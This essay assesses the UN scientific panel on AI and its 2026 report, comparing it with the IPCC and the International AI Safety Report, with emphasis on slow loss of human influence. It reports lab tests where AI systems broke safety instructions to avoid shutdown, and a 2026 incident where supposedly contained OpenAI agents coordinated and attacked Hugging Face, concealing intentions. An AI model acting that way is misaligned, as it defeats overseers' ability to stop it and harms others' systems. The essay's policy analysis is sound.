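Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and lose their authority if they sacrifice one for the other. Choosing members from 37 countries helps the panel's legitimacy. It may also help its credibility, because a finding that American, Chinese, Russian and Iranian experts all accept is hard to dismiss as one country's propaganda.

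Most of the panel's members are computer scientists or engineers, and some work for technology companies, including Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Industry experts were very useful in the ozone assessments, but many of them came from companies that bought CFCs and wanted alternatives. The closest equivalents for a study of human influence would be people who run benefits offices, courts or newsrooms that buy AI.

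### A report in six weeks

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. In between, it held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, told reporters that the writing took about a month and a half and that the figures ran through May, according to a United Nations transcript. The IPCC has allowed two years for its report on cities, including time for outside comments on the drafts. The AI panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication.

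According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the report is valuable mainly because experts from different countries and disciplines agreed so quickly, and it gives them a template to extend. They agreed broadly, but the panel did not expect every member to endorse every point. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Her description matches what Oppenheimer and colleagues said about the IPCC and the ice sheets, so the panel will probably understate risks that its members disagree about.

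Governments do not approve any of the panel's text. Bengio defended this at the launch by pointing to the political wrangling over IPCC summaries, and said that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences. The panel avoids the weakening that took place in Madrid, but approval also commits governments to a text, and without it any government can disown what the panel writes.

Much of the report concerns the speed of technical progress. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In laboratory tests, AI systems violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and the panel concluded that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%.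 Companies produced 91% of notable new models in 2025.

The benefits are also substantial, but they depend on local conditions. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and it prevented blindness because a network of clinics could treat the patients it identified. The evidence on jobs varies by country. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish studies found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

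Some passages come close to giving advice. The panel writes that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems, and that the most urgent change in governance is to regulate the systems that spread persuasive content rather than individual posts. Bradley McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that such questions are political, however the panel describes them. He points out that the panel warns about the power of a few companies while favouring a rapid spread of AI that would depend on those companies' investment. The criticism is fair, though it does not affect the accuracy of the panel's figures. The panel could separate assessment from advice more strictly by giving governments the likely effects of each policy without saying which policies are needed.

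### The evidence dilemma

The panel borrows its central idea, the "evidence dilemma", from the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments that act early must rely on weak evidence, but if they wait for strong evidence they may act too late.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution costs $2 billion and would prevent $50 billion in harm. Experts put the chance of that harm at 10%, and two more years of research would show whether it is real. Acting now costs $2 billion whether or not the harm is real. The expected cost of waiting depends on how much of the harm can no longer be prevented after those two years.

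| Share of the harm that waiting makes unpreventable | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% × $2bn = $0.2bn | Wait |
| 36% | 10% × ($2bn + $18bn) = $2bn | Either |
| 50% | 10% × ($2bn + $25bn) = $2.7bn | Act now |

The probability of harm is the same in every row. A panel can therefore help a government decide before anyone knows whether the harm is real, by estimating how much will become irreversible in the meantime. In the twenty agencies, the panel would need to find out how long it takes to train a new caseworker and whether anyone who could teach the job still works there.

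The panel notes that mistakes with AI are not always reversible, but it does not estimate how quickly any particular harm becomes irreversible. Such estimates would be useful in later reports and might be easier to agree on than the probability of a distant outcome.

### Parts of a slow risk

Guterres said that the panel would assess AI's real impacts "across economies and societies" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The first report covers many of the changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but never uses the term "gradual disempowerment". Its 386 references include a paper by Kasirzadeh on AI agents, but not her work on gradual catastrophe or the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

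In the economic chapter, the panel describes a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which output rises about tenfold, but wages fall sharply once machines do more than about 80% of tasks, and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. The panel also warns that countries that tax labour could lose revenue if income shifts to the owners of AI. It treats this potential loss of revenue as a fiscal problem, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also see a threat to democracy.

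The panel's chapter on democracy describes "epistemic erosion", a gradual decline in people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood, and "synthetic consensus", AI-generated content that makes an opinion look more popular than it is. Experiments have shown that extra training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and that its false claims persuade people as effectively as its true ones. These experiments measure the effect of single conversations, so they do not show how ten years of such conversations would affect a country.

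The panel discusses autonomy in a chapter that also covers culture, mental health and children's safety. Most of the evidence there concerns individuals, such as people who become dependent on AI companions. The governance chapter comes closer to addressing institutions. In it, the panel observes that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement that clearly specifies when people can intervene, whether they can reverse a decision and who is accountable. Having a person check the output at the end of a process does not automatically improve it, for example when a caseworker clicks "approve" without studying the file.

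The panel also cites research on the loss of skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between patients could explain some of the fall. But the study shows that it is practical to test for lost skills in this way, and a benefits agency could measure much the same thing by switching off its software for a week.

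The panel says openly that the path from individual use of AI to effects on society is poorly understood, and that existing evidence captures snapshots but "not the cumulative trajectory". This accurately describes the main gap in research on slow, diffuse risks. Nobody has collected the data that would fill it, so the panel did what it could by acknowledging the gap.

The panel added to the problem of missing data by dividing its findings into seven domains. Wages, public debate, personal autonomy and oversight each appear in a different chapter, and the panel assigned no chapter to how losses in one might weaken the others. It could start on this without new data by asking members from several working groups to write a joint chapter on which of these connections researchers have tested.

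### The other international assessment

The *International AI Safety Report* is a useful comparison. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, asked for the series (Bengio, 2026). Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February 2026.

| | UN panel | *International AI Safety Report* |
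|---|---|---|
| Source of its mandate | UN General Assembly | Governments at the Bletchley summit |
| Authors | 40 members appointed by the Assembly | More than 100 experts led by the chair |
| Role of governments | They vote on the members but not on the text | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominate advisers |
| Control of the text | The members | The experts |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
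| Between full reports | Thematic briefs | Shorter "key updates", two of them in late 2025 |
| Human autonomy | Shares a chapter with culture and child safety | Has its own section, next to one on jobs |

The *International AI Safety Report* treats the loss of autonomy as a systemic risk, one that arises from widespread use of AI rather than a fault in a single system. Its section on this risk covers weaker critical thinking, excessive trust in automated advice and attachment to AI companions. Like the UN report, it deals mostly with effects on individuals. The first edition, in January 2025, also distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems resist people, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions and stop supervising them. That edition concentrated on the active kind, although the passive kind is close to what happens in the twenty agencies.

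Agreement between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio helps to lead both and the UN panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several of its main claims, including the evidence dilemma. They also share a political problem, because the United States did not back the second edition of that report either.

Their differences could still be useful. The safety report can go into technical detail without needing to interest every UN member. The UN panel has a standing mandate and must present its findings to all members. A division of labour like the one Pouget and Dennis suggested in 2024 would leave slow social effects mainly to the UN panel.

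### Geneva and the first thematic brief

Governments had five days to read the UN report before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. The panel published the executive summary in all six official UN languages and the full text in English and French. More than 30 panel members were due to attend, according to the United Nations. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the meeting. Ressa had said beforehand that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", but under the resolution the chairs' task was to summarise the discussion, and no government had to accept a finding or change a policy as a result.

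The report was out of date almost immediately. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities and had meant to keep them contained. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

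The panel had not predicted the attack, but it had warned in its report that researchers poorly understood the risks from groups of agents and that existing tests could not reliably detect agents that hid what they were doing. This general warning remained accurate, but the report's evidence was soon out of date. Its clearest examples of agents violating safety instructions had come from laboratories, and a much more serious one occurred outside the laboratory ten days after publication.

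On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, which it summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio said that, in a real system, an agent had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to do so. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected and safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety rules and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that such systems would stay controllable.

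Ten weeks from attack to brief is quick for an international body, but the choice of subject is less encouraging for work on slow risks. In July the panel had listed possible subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety, financial markets and courts. It instead wrote about an attack that made headlines around the world. A gradual loss of influence will probably never produce an event like that, so the panel would have to schedule a brief on it deliberately. The list was not exhaustive, and the panel said it was ready to take on tasks from governments, so any member state could ask for such a brief.

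The brief also defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. All the software in the twenty agencies could fall outside this definition, since it does what officials ask and they can switch it off. The officials would still lose influence, because they could no longer do the work without it.

### How fast a report goes out of date

The panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. With a doubling time of *d* months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table compares this growth over the ten weeks between the attack and the brief, the year between annual reports, and the typical six years between IPCC assessments.

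| Interval | Growth if the length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Six years | about 1,250 times | about 262,000 times |

The last row shows why the IPCC's schedule would make no sense for AI capabilities, although it shouldn't be read as a forecast, because few trends of this kind continue for six years. Even with an annual report, a minister would be relying on last year's figures when systems may be able to complete tasks several times longer.

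The usual reply is that annual assessment suits slow risks better than fast ones. Organisations adopt technology much more slowly than laboratories improve it, because they have to retrain staff, rewrite contracts and sometimes change the law. The panel makes a similar point about electricity, which reached factories decades before it made them much more productive.

Employment figures support this reply. The panel took its 15% figure for young American workers from research that Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published in 2025. The same economists estimated in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. If the two figures are comparable, the gap grew by about four percentage points in a year. A panel that reports annually can easily track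 a change of that size, while a weekly bulletin would mostly record noise.

The reply assumes that the data are recent. Bengio told reporters at the launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, during which the technology changes. A panel that may only review existing research is subject to the same delay. In the twenty agencies, the share of decisions that depend on AI rises by ten percentage points a year. If the panel relied on a two-year-old study, it would report a share of 30% in the year when the true share reached Parliament's limit of 50%. Publishing more often would not help, because each new report would be just as far behind. The panel would need more recent data, or would have to estimate the current share from the old figures and say how uncertain the estimate was.

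### Data that companies choose to share

Some of the most recent data belong to AI companies, which can see how millions of people use their systems. The panel says government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures. Resolution 79/325 gives the panel no right to ask for more. The IPCC rarely faces this problem, because anyone with the right instruments can measure the atmosphere.

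Voluntary sharing can mislead the panel even if every published figure is true. Suppose five companies with equal numbers of users each measure the share of their users who follow AI advice without checking it, and get 1%, 2%, 3%, 8% and 11%. If only the companies with results below 5% publish them, the panel will calculate an average of 2% when the true average is 5%. To detect the bias, the panel would need to know which companies had withheld their results.

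The panel suggests giving national statistical offices access to company data in a form that protects users' privacy. It notes that there is no common standard for analysing such data, and that developers who release their models for anyone to download may not know how people use them. At the launch, Ressa said that access for official statisticians and independent evaluators would let economists measure AI's effects instead of relying on forecasts that differ tenfold.

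In September 2026 *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for embedded evaluators, independent experts who would work inside AI companies. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Such evaluators might have noticed OpenAI's agents exchanging messages before the agents attacked anyone. Their contracts would determine whether they could tell the UN panel what they saw.

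They could also study the loss of human influence inside AI companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. An evaluator could find out how much of that code a person had read, how often people rejected Claude's code, and whether engineers could still maintain the system without Claude. A panel would ask a benefits agency much the same questions, but AI companies may face them years earlier than anyone else.

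Embedded evaluators would be much less useful for studying the agencies. An evaluator at Anthropic might see how many requests an agency sent to Claude, unless the contract kept that private. She could not see whether the agency still employed caseworkers who could decide a claim, how long claimants would wait if the software failed, or whether the minister felt able to change supplier. If the agency switched to a model running on its own computers, it would no longer appear in her data.

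The agencies hold most of that information, and they answer to governments, not AI companies. A government could require each agency to publish each year the share of decisions it makes with AI, the number of staff who can decide cases without it, and the results of a week with the software switched off. The UN panel could develop common definitions so that figures from Kenya and Canada could be compared, as the acid rain convention did for its monitoring stations. The panel's mandate would allow it to describe what such a rule would reveal, but not to recommend the rule.
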